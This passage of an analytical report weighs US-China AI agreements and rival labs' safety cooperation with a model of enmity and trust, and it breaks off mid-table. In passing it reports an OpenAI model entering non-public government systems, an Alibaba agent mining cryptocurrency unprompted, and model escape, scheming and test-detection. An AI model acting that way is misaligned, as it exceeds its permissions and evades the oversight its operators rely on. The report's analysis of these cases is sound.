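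Acts that require sacrifice can also mislead, because governments don't always make sacrifices out of friendliness. A government might admit inspectors because it is terrified of an AI disaster. In the race model, this fear lowers enmity, e, by making a rival's success look less bad compared with a disaster. An observer would be right to expect the government to take fewer risks to win, but wrong to infer that it wished its rival well. If a new safety method made the worst disasters impossible, the government's enmity could rise again.

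A company might also open its models to a rival because its government insists, in which case the act is better evidence about the government than about the company. But CSET notes that companies' motives may differ from those of their home country, so a Chinese developer's openness or an American developer's secrecy would not be good evidence of what its government wants.

Observers can sometimes separate these motives by waiting for one to disappear. If a company keeps giving a rival access to its models after the law requiring it expires, that law can no longer be the reason.

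## What Washington and Beijing have agreed and restricted on AI

Since 2024, the American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to American officials, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Almost any government could have agreed to these things, whatever its intentions. They have also restricted trade in chips or high-tech materials, often at some cost to their own companies.

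### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) attributes this partly to American officials wanting to discuss technical matters while Chinese officials wanted a broader conversation. Seth Center, who led the American team, thought China's "scripted" diplomacy did not suit a subject as new and fluid as AI. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.

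The two governments held no more official AI talks until after Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The leaders agreed there to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* American officials hoped to hold at least one round before Xi visited Washington in September. They also wanted a joint working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate.

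Accusations multiplied over the summer. In July, Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) quoted a person familiar with the trade talks who complained of Chinese measures against American companies and warned that "continued escalations will have consequences". On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese developers of systematically extracting data from American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry replied that such "distillation", training one model on another's answers, was standard in the industry, and threatened to retaliate if the United States penalised Chinese developers.

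After many delays, the two sides added AI to trade talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, a few days before Xi's visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

### The September agreement

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the American version of the terms in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published its own version, which also appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

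| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text still uses the term "AI".

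Neither text commits a government to slow down, open a model to inspection or relax a restriction. The AI terms are one of eight items on the Chinese list. The two militaries also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw it as an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship.

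Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a Reuters report republished by ChinaTechNews.

### What happened in November

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent described a more ambitious dialogue than the September texts did. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary did not list model testing or human command as topics. By then neither government had announced a separate date for the November exchange.

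Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement would extend the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to other kinds of force.

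The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control and that Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", but it does not mention a military agreement. Bessent may have made a general remark sound like a commitment, or Beijing may have preferred not to publicise one. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

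Trump also opposed global AI regulation while in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Neither Xiong's account nor Bessent's remarks after the meeting mention a separate session. Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

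### The restrictions

Washington tightened its chip controls in the same week. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule on overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent chips they are not allowed to buy. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

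The cost test also works for restrictions, where the reverse question is whether a government with little enmity would have done the same. The table lists the main restrictions, what each costs the government or country behind it, and a possible motive other than enmity.

| Act | Cost to the side that did it | Another possible motive |
|---|---|---|
| American chip controls, from October 2022 | Lost sales for American chipmakers | Fear of military use |
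| Chinese controls on rare earths, 2025 | Lost exports | Retaliation for American tariffs |
| Chinese warning to AI leaders not to visit the United States, 2025 | Fewer foreign contacts | Protecting secrets |
| Chinese limits on buying Nvidia's H200 chips, 2026 | Less computing power | Building a domestic chip industry |
| A new AI organisation in Shanghai, July 2026 | Little | Influence, or a real wish for cooperation |
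| American rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | Lost sales to overseas data centres | Closing a gap in the older controls |

None of these acts requires much enmity, since distrust alone can motivate an export control and even friendly trading partners retaliate.

The limits on H200 chips are the most surprising item. By one estimate, China has about a seventh of America's computing power, and the H200 is the most advanced chip the United States will license for sale there. Yet Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China tried to develop its own. A government that expected the next year or two to decide the race would probably buy every chip it could. Beijing seems to be accepting slower progress now in exchange for independence later. This suggests that it expects a long contest or fears that the United States will cut off the supply. It is weak evidence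 of how much Beijing would mind an American success.

The Shanghai organisation is harder to classify. China founded it with 28 other countries and presents it as cooperation, but it also gives China a forum for setting AI rules without American leadership. Chinese commentators interpreted Washington's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. According to Asia Times (2026), they thought American officials feared Beijing was gaining an advantage, particularly after it had won so many partners.

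### What an incident alert would give away

The incident channel is the only part of the September agreement that could require a real sacrifice. Bessent described it as a way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. A warning that a model had escaped its testing environment would reveal something about the model's abilities and a flaw in the developer's security. A hostile rival could exploit that flaw if the developer had not yet fixed it.

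Companies already disclose some incidents. OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service in June 2026, and Alibaba has revealed that one of its coding agents mined cryptocurrency without being instructed to. With an official alert, the rival would learn of such an incident sooner, but it would learn little that it could not read in the news.

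An alert about a secret incident would be much better evidence of trustworthiness. Suppose an observer gives even odds that a government is trustworthy, and thinks there is a 20% chance each year of a serious incident that the public does not hear about. A trustworthy government would report such an incident half the time, and an untrustworthy one a tenth of the time. By Bayes' rule, an alert would raise the observer's probability that the government is trustworthy from 0.50 to 0.83. A year of silence would lower it only to 0.48, because there may have been nothing to report, so an unused channel provides almost no evidence about either side.

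The governments have not announced who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

Earlier agreements were more specific. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use an existing nuclear communication link for inquiries about cybersecurity incidents. The text, archived by The American Presidency Project, lists the offices in Washington and Moscow whose staff would answer around the clock. In 2015 the United States and China agreed on a hotline for disputes over requests for help with malicious cyber activity. They planned to start an accompanying dialogue by the end of that year and hold it twice a year after that, according to the White House text in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set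 Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015).

The details may be missing only because the channel is so new. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis comes. Even routine test calls would help build that habit, though they would not show whether either side would admit a serious failure.

### Has either side given up anything?

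Here is how the cost test applies to the cooperative acts, along with American sales of the H200:

| Act | Exposes something useful? | Expensive to reverse? | Can the other side check it? | Would a hostile government gain anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | No | No | No | Yes, if it fears an accidental launch |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | A little | No | Only that officials attend | Yes, by learning about its rival |
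| Incident channel, 2026 | Not until someone sends an alert | No | Only that the line works | Yes, by receiving alerts |
| Military agreement described by Bessent, 2026 | No | No | No | Yes, in reputation |
| American sales of H200 chips | Yes, computing power | Partly, because China keeps the chips it has bought | Yes | Yes, in revenue |

The first four acts are signals that a state can send without giving up much. The military agreement is especially hard to check, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved what a computer recommended. Bessent said there was "nothing to do with competition" in the promise, meaning that neither side gives up an advantage by making it.

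The chip sales are weak evidence of Washington's goodwill. They come closest to a sacrifice, since they could help Chinese developers catch up, but they also earn money for Nvidia and appeal to officials who want the world to run on American technology. Washington also did not offer them as part of the AI agreement.

China may have made a quieter concession by agreeing to the dialogue without any public promise of looser chip controls, which it has often asked for as a condition of talking about AI. An adviser to the Chinese government suggested that Beijing no longer needed the condition because Chinese developers had released so many impressive models. The best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15% early in 2026 and 3% by October, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). China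 has long avoided negotiating where it thinks it is behind, so a smaller gap might make it more willing to talk even if its view of the United States has not changed.

### Distrust or limited cooperation

One reading of this record is that distrust will defeat any serious cooperation. Many Chinese officials suspect that talk of AI safety is an excuse to preserve America's lead, while American officials allege that China sends spies to unofficial dialogues. American negotiators also struggle to find out who has the authority to make a deal, because several Chinese agencies oversee AI. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, said before the September summit that the two governments were unlikely to agree on concrete joint steps, and that progress "might also need some accident or crisis".

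Others see room for limited cooperation between rivals with a shared fear. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hopes for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition, such as technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes "selective sharing", which could begin with incidents that are already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thinks it is too early for arms control but the two sides could discuss standards and guidelines. *China Daily*, which reported these views, is owned by the Chinese state and has reason to emphasise the prospects for cooperation, but all three men work at institutions in the United States.

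Some of the shared fear is real. An analyst interviewed in ICAS's *Trump's visit may help set the groundwork for both sides* identified a common interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other third parties. Xue Lan, who heads the Chinese government's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not improve themselves continuously without human involvement. Such fears lower enmity, e, by making a disaster look worse.

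But each government also fears the other's AI. Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, warned in September that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons. Bessent said in November that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. This fear lowers trust in the rival's safety, t, which gives each side more reason to win. Both readings can be partly right, since two governments might have fairly low enmity and still trust each other too little to sign a demanding agreement.

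They make different predictions about most of what could happen next:

| | If distrust prevails | If limited cooperation lasts |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Delays and prepared statements | Regular meetings of technical officials |
| Incident channel | Silence, or accusations | Named staff, agreed criteria and eventually an alert |
| Response to the next American control | Beijing suspends the talks | The talks continue |
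| Chip controls | They tighten | They tighten |

Tighter chip controls would fit either reading, because rivals who cooperate on safety would still compete. The talks in Shenzhen went ahead on the day the remote-access rule took effect, which slightly favours limited cooperation. Jiang's forecast was also a little too pessimistic, since the governments agreed on an incident channel, though not on a working group. But the vagueness of the channel and the uncertainty over the November exchange fit the distrustful reading.

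Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Another general statement about human control would be likely under either reading. A published definition of an incident, or the names of the offices that will answer calls, would be better evidence that the two governments intend to use the line.

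## Safety cooperation between competing AI developers

American AI developers have cooperated on safety more closely than the American and Chinese governments have. They share information about attacks on their models, and two of them have tested each other's products and published the faults they found. But most of these acts required the companies to give up little or protected them from a common threat, so developers with high enmity toward each other might have done the same.

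### The Frontier Model Forum

In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that works on AI safety and security. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum has allocated more than $10 million in funding, according to *The AI Security Landscape*, its executive director's testimony to Congress in June 2026.

All the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

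| Kind of information | Example | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules | A chance to fix the same flaw in its own model |
| Threats | Signs that a hacker is trying to break into a developer's systems | Early warning |
| Capabilities of concern | A model that can help design a biological weapon | Knowledge of how advanced the other company is |

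Sharing warnings about capabilities could hurt a company the most. If a developer told its rivals that an unreleased model could help design a weapon, the rivals would learn something about how far ahead it is. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, competitors that learn they are close to each other may cut back on safety to get ahead, so a candid warning could make a race more dangerous.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update*, members have exchanged all three kinds of information. Its examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, none of which would reveal much about a company's lead. The Forum has also used the shared material to write guidance on biology and hacking prompts that could be legitimate or harmful. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users,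 the Forum helped them notify researchers at the other companies.

Outsiders can check very little of this. The agreement is voluntary and its full text is not public, as an online commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*. It is therefore unclear whether members face any penalty for withholding information. A company could share many minor jailbreaks and withhold a serious one, so the amount of sharing would be a poor measure of trust even if the Forum published it.

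### Sharing data on model copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models by distillation. Each company had already complained about such attempts separately. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and that Google had reported an increase in attempts without naming anyone.

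Developers can't stop copiers simply by restricting access. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. A copier that one company blocks can also move to another, so each company benefits from knowing which suspicious accounts the others have found.

The companies also have a commercial reason to share these data. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that many of the leading Chinese models allegedly trained on Western ones are cheaper or free to run. The American companies could therefore cooperate against a common competitor without being on good terms with each other.

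Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each have a 40% chance of winning the race and a Chinese developer has a 20% chance, and that all three would build AI safely. By sharing data, the American companies cut the Chinese developer's chance to 10% and gain five percentage points each. OpenAI's expected payoff then changes by:

0.10 × (its enmity toward the Chinese developer) − 0.05 × (its enmity toward Anthropic)

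OpenAI gains from sharing unless it minds Anthropic's success more than twice as much as the Chinese developer's. For example, if its enmity is 0.3 toward the Chinese developer and 0.5 toward Anthropic, sharing is still worth 0.005 to it. Sharing would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's enmities if Anthropic gained all ten points, because OpenAI would then benefit only if it minded Anthropic's success less than the Chinese developer's.

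### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API, the interface outside programmers use. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models that would have interfered with the tests.

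The findings below combine OpenAI's report with the account of Anthropic's in The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*:

| Tester | What it tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores |
| OpenAI | Obeying the system's instructions when a user contradicts them | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
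| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Avoiding made-up answers | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made up more |
| OpenAI | Scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |
| Anthropic | Alignment with safety goals | o3 did better than Anthropic's own models |
| Anthropic | Resisting misuse | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable |

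The scores are only a rough guide to which models were safer. OpenAI knew its own models much better than Anthropic's and cautioned against exact comparisons. Its testers had also written the contradictory instructions to trick OpenAI's models, which probably gave Claude an advantage. On one set of jailbreaks, Claude seemed to do worse than o3 until OpenAI corrected for the automatic grader's mistakes.

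Neither company took a large risk. The models were already on sale, so a rival could have run many of the same tests as an ordinary customer. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out, and it used its report to describe how GPT-5 improved on some of the weaknesses Anthropic had found.

OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and wrote that common testing tools would make "future iterations" easier. Regular tests would be better evidence of cooperation than a single round, because companies could not choose to take part only when their models were likely to do well or were about to be replaced.

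### Joint statements and promises

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on cryptography. While testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. They had promptly told the US government, and they withheld how and exactly when they found the weaknesses. They also now planned to switch their own systems to safer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

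The statement revealed that both companies had models capable of such discoveries, and each gave up the chance to announce its discoveries alone. But because they had found the weaknesses separately, neither needed to share a discovery with the other. They had also consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, so the joint announcement may be better evidence of what the government wanted than of how the companies regard each other.

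It also served the companies' shared interest in avoiding restrictions on their research, an interest they would have even if they detested each other. They defended their testing of how well models can break cryptography, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries.

Larger groups have issued statements that required even less of their signatories. In Anthropic's two-sentence *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies supported the government's call to adopt the new standards. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The signatories revealed no secrets by signing, and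 any that sell security products stood to gain from the letter.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea while talking to the Speaker of the House at the state dinner for Xi Jinping, and then circulated a draft.

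The signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give safety staff enough authority, bring in outside evaluators and have an independent board committee review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it.

Under deadlines the White House published in December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. However, Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

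The six companies made these promises in parallel, and none of them gained access to another's internal work. Thorough audits could still raise trust if rivals were allowed to read them, because each company would have better evidence of how safely the others work (t). Merely hiring an auditor is much weaker evidence, since a careless company could do it as easily as a careful one.

### Employees who backed a rival

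Some support for competitors has come from employees. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a term it had previously applied only to foreign companies. Anthropic had refused a contract that did not rule out using its AI for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hours after Anthropic sued, employees of Google and OpenAI filed a court brief supporting it. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reports 37 signatories, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

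The Google and OpenAI employees who backed Anthropic in its legal fight signed as individuals. Hours after Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI made its own deal, and the two companies' chief executives traded insults in public, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. A researcher who studied OpenAI's staff could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about its enmity toward Anthropic from one who studied its leaders. The deal is weak evidence of hostility, because a company on good terms with Anthropic might also have wanted the business.

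The signatories also had some self-interest in the brief, because if the government could blacklist Anthropic over a contract dispute, it could do the same to Google or OpenAI. They argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. In a separate brief in June, Industry Trade Associations (2026) also asked the court to rule in Anthropic's favour.

Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI had earlier signed an open letter urging their own leaders to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused. Their employers could have lost military contracts by refusing, which was arguably a larger sacrifice than the brief called for. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the Pentagon deal. She cited concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons, so her resignation is better evidence of her principles than of her attitude toward Anthropic.

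### Who cooperates with whom

Three of these arrangements had clear lists of members or signatories:

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | September accord | Eight-company cryptography statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia, SpaceX (xAI) | No | Yes | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | No | No | No |

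The number of joint acts between two developers mostly reflects how many problems they share, rather than how friendly they are. By this count, OpenAI and Anthropic would be the friendliest pair, because they tested each other's models and issued a joint statement. But both have very capable models and face the same attackers and regulators, so they have more occasions to cooperate than OpenAI and Nvidia do.

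The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other developers of frontier AI. Including xAI would be an interesting test, given the feud between its owner, Elon Musk, and OpenAI.

Chinese and American developers have made some similar promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the same voluntary safety commitments as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of their own. Neither set of commitments gives one company access to another's models.

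Many Chinese developers, though, expose more in one respect than OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. They publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so any rival can download a model and test it without permission. They also can't take the weights back. This would be a large sacrifice if it had no commercial benefit, but free models attract users and help a company that is behind win a market. It is therefore poor evidence of goodwill toward American companies.

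### What the acts cost

The cost test gives these results for the main acts:

| Act | What the companies exposed | Hard to reverse? | Who can check it? | What a hostile company would gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing through the Forum | Flaws and attackers' methods | Yes for shared data, but a member can stop sharing | Other members, in part | Fixes for its own models |
| Sharing data on copying | Details of suspicious users | As above | The companies involved, in part | Weaker Chinese competitors |
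| Testing each other's models | Faults in models already on sale | Yes for the published results, but neither had to repeat the tests | Anyone can read the results | Free testing and a better reputation |
| Joint cryptography statement | That their models could find such weaknesses | Yes | The US government | Influence over how officials and the public respond |
| September accord | Nothing yet | No | The auditors, in part | A defence against stricter laws |
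| Employees' court brief | Their names and disagreement with the government | Yes | Anyone | Protection for their own employers |

The mutual tests rank highest, mainly because the companies published results that embarrassed both. The accord ranks lowest for now, but this could change if the auditors get real access and their findings affect what a company releases.

### Is it public relations?

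A sceptic could attribute most of this cooperation to the companies' concern for their reputations. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing what could be record share offerings, have to persuade investors that business is good and governments that their models are safe. One company's failure can also harm the others. Duball traces the latest push for safety measures to the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the incident.

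Suppose a company discovers a jailbreak that also works on a rival's model. If it keeps quiet and the rival suffers a scandal, the company will gain customers worth 3 but face new regulations that cost it 5. Warning the rival would leave the company 2 better off, so it might give the warning even if it rather disliked the rival. If the customers were worth 9, warning the rival would leave it 4 worse off and would be much better evidence of low enmity.

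Cooperation may also exclude competitors or delay or prevent new laws. Only members of the Forum receive its warnings, and the data on copying help American companies against cheaper Chinese ones. The accord substitutes for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued in response that reducing the risks would require legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that lead developers to make unsafe decisions.

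The mutual tests are the best evidence against the sceptic's view. Two companies that cared only about appearances would probably not have published that GPT-4.1 was easier to misuse, or that Claude refused to answer so often. Each also reported some results in which the other's models did better than its own. Suppose a company with low enmity would publish such a result 80% of the time, and one with high enmity would do so 50% of the time to look honest. By Bayes' rule, an observer who initially thought low and high enmity equally likely should then put the probability of low enmity at about 0.62.

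That change is modest, and the percentages are guesses. The tests are more useful as evidence about the other half of the race model, because each company learned something from them about how safe its rival's models were.

### What a costly act would look like

OpenAI and Anthropic's next exchange would be better evidence of trust if they tested each other's models before release and gave up any right to block publication of the results. If one of them delayed a launch because the other's staff had found a serious fault, that would be even stronger evidence, since the delay would give the rival time to get ahead.

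Under the September accord, a signatory could also let a competitor choose its auditor. That auditor would probably be stricter than one that wants the company to hire it again. The largest sacrifice would be for OpenAI to keep its 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence.

Companies sometimes cite antitrust law as a reason not to cooperate further, and for some agreements it is a real obstacle. American law forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably, and safety may not be an excuse. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed to delay their next models, they would have reason to fear a similar ruling.

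Antitrust law is a much weaker reason for refusing to share information about flaws. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange information about vulnerabilities under rules meant to comply with antitrust law, and OpenAI and Anthropic openly tested each other's models. Some uncertainty remains because a warning about a new capability might also reveal a company's product plans. In May 2026 the Forum called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

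A company that is unsure whether antitrust law allows a particular agreement can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge the agreement. Asking takes little effort, so a request would be only weak evidence that the company wanted to cooperate. But if a company kept citing antitrust law and never asked, its rivals could reasonably suspect that the law was an excuse.

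## Feuds and lawsuits between AI company leaders

The heads of American AI companies cooperate on safety while suing and insulting each other. These feuds are a poor measure of enmity, because companies also attack competitors for commercial reasons. But Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed emails in which OpenAI's founders explained why they did not want Google, or one another, to control powerful AI. Those emails are probably the most direct evidence of any developer's enmity.

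### Musk's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, and gave it $38 million. He left its board in 2018 after a dispute over who would control a planned for-profit company. In 2023 he launched the AI developer xAI, and in 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported his claim that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity and enriched themselves.

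OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a non-profit forever and that Musk was attacking a competitor. According to Time (2026), OpenAI's lead lawyer told jurors that it was "too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor".

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the jury's finding and dismissed his claims, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk said he would appeal.

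Musk had asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board, end the company's for-profit status and award any damages to its charitable arm. He would not have kept the money, so greed is an unlikely motive, but he could have made these demands to protect a charity or to weaken a competitor.

OpenAI countersued Musk in April 2025, accusing him of using press attacks, harassing legal claims and a "sham bid" for its assets to slow it down (OpenAI, 2025). The bid was an unsolicited offer of $97 billion. A judge let the counterclaims go ahead that August, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). A sincere bid would be weak evidence of enmity, because many companies would like to buy a successful rival, but a sham bid would be better evidence because its only purpose would be to hold OpenAI back.

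### Lawsuits as a business tactic

Musk's companies have also sued OpenAI over trade secrets and over its partnership with Apple.

| Lawsuit | Allegation | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| xAI against OpenAI | OpenAI obtained trade secrets through former xAI staff | A judge dismissed it in June 2026 |
| xAI against Apple and OpenAI | Their deal to put ChatGPT on the iPhone broke antitrust law | xAI settled with Apple in September 2026 but is still suing OpenAI |
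| Apple against OpenAI | OpenAI took Apple's trade secrets | Apple filed it in July 2026 |

In the trade-secrets case, the judge found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an engineer, Xuechen Li, to steal from xAI (South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). She had dismissed an earlier version of the complaint, and this time she did not let xAI amend it, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. OpenAI then asked her to make xAI pay $1 million in legal fees.

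A few days before OpenAI asked for its legal fees from xAI, Apple also sued OpenAI over trade secrets (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*). Apple had been OpenAI's partner on the iPhone. If even partners sue each other over trade secrets, xAI's suit is weak evidence of unusual hostility.

Musk's decision to settle with Apple and keep suing OpenAI looks more personal, though Apple may have offered terms that OpenAI would not. OpenAI asked to see the settlement because it thought the terms might undermine the remaining claims against it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. The judge refused (AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026)).

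Poaching staff is even weaker evidence of enmity, because a company gains from hiring a good engineer no matter which company loses them. But it can cause hostility. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reported Musk's testimony that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, never spoke to him again after Musk recruited Sutskever to OpenAI. On the day of OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind, Google's AI company, was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers". OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each.

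### What OpenAI's founders wrote about losing

These emails contain the founders' clearest statements about who should build advanced AI:

| Date | Writer and recipient | Words | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2015 | Altman to Musk | "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first" | A preference about who wins, without a reason |
| 22 February 2016 | Musk to Brockman | If DeepMind wins, "it will be really bad news" | e above 0 |
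| 20 September 2017 | Sutskever and Brockman to Musk and Altman | OpenAI's goal is "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" | e above 0 toward anyone who would rule alone |
| 31 January 2018 | Brockman to Musk | "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" | e below 1 |

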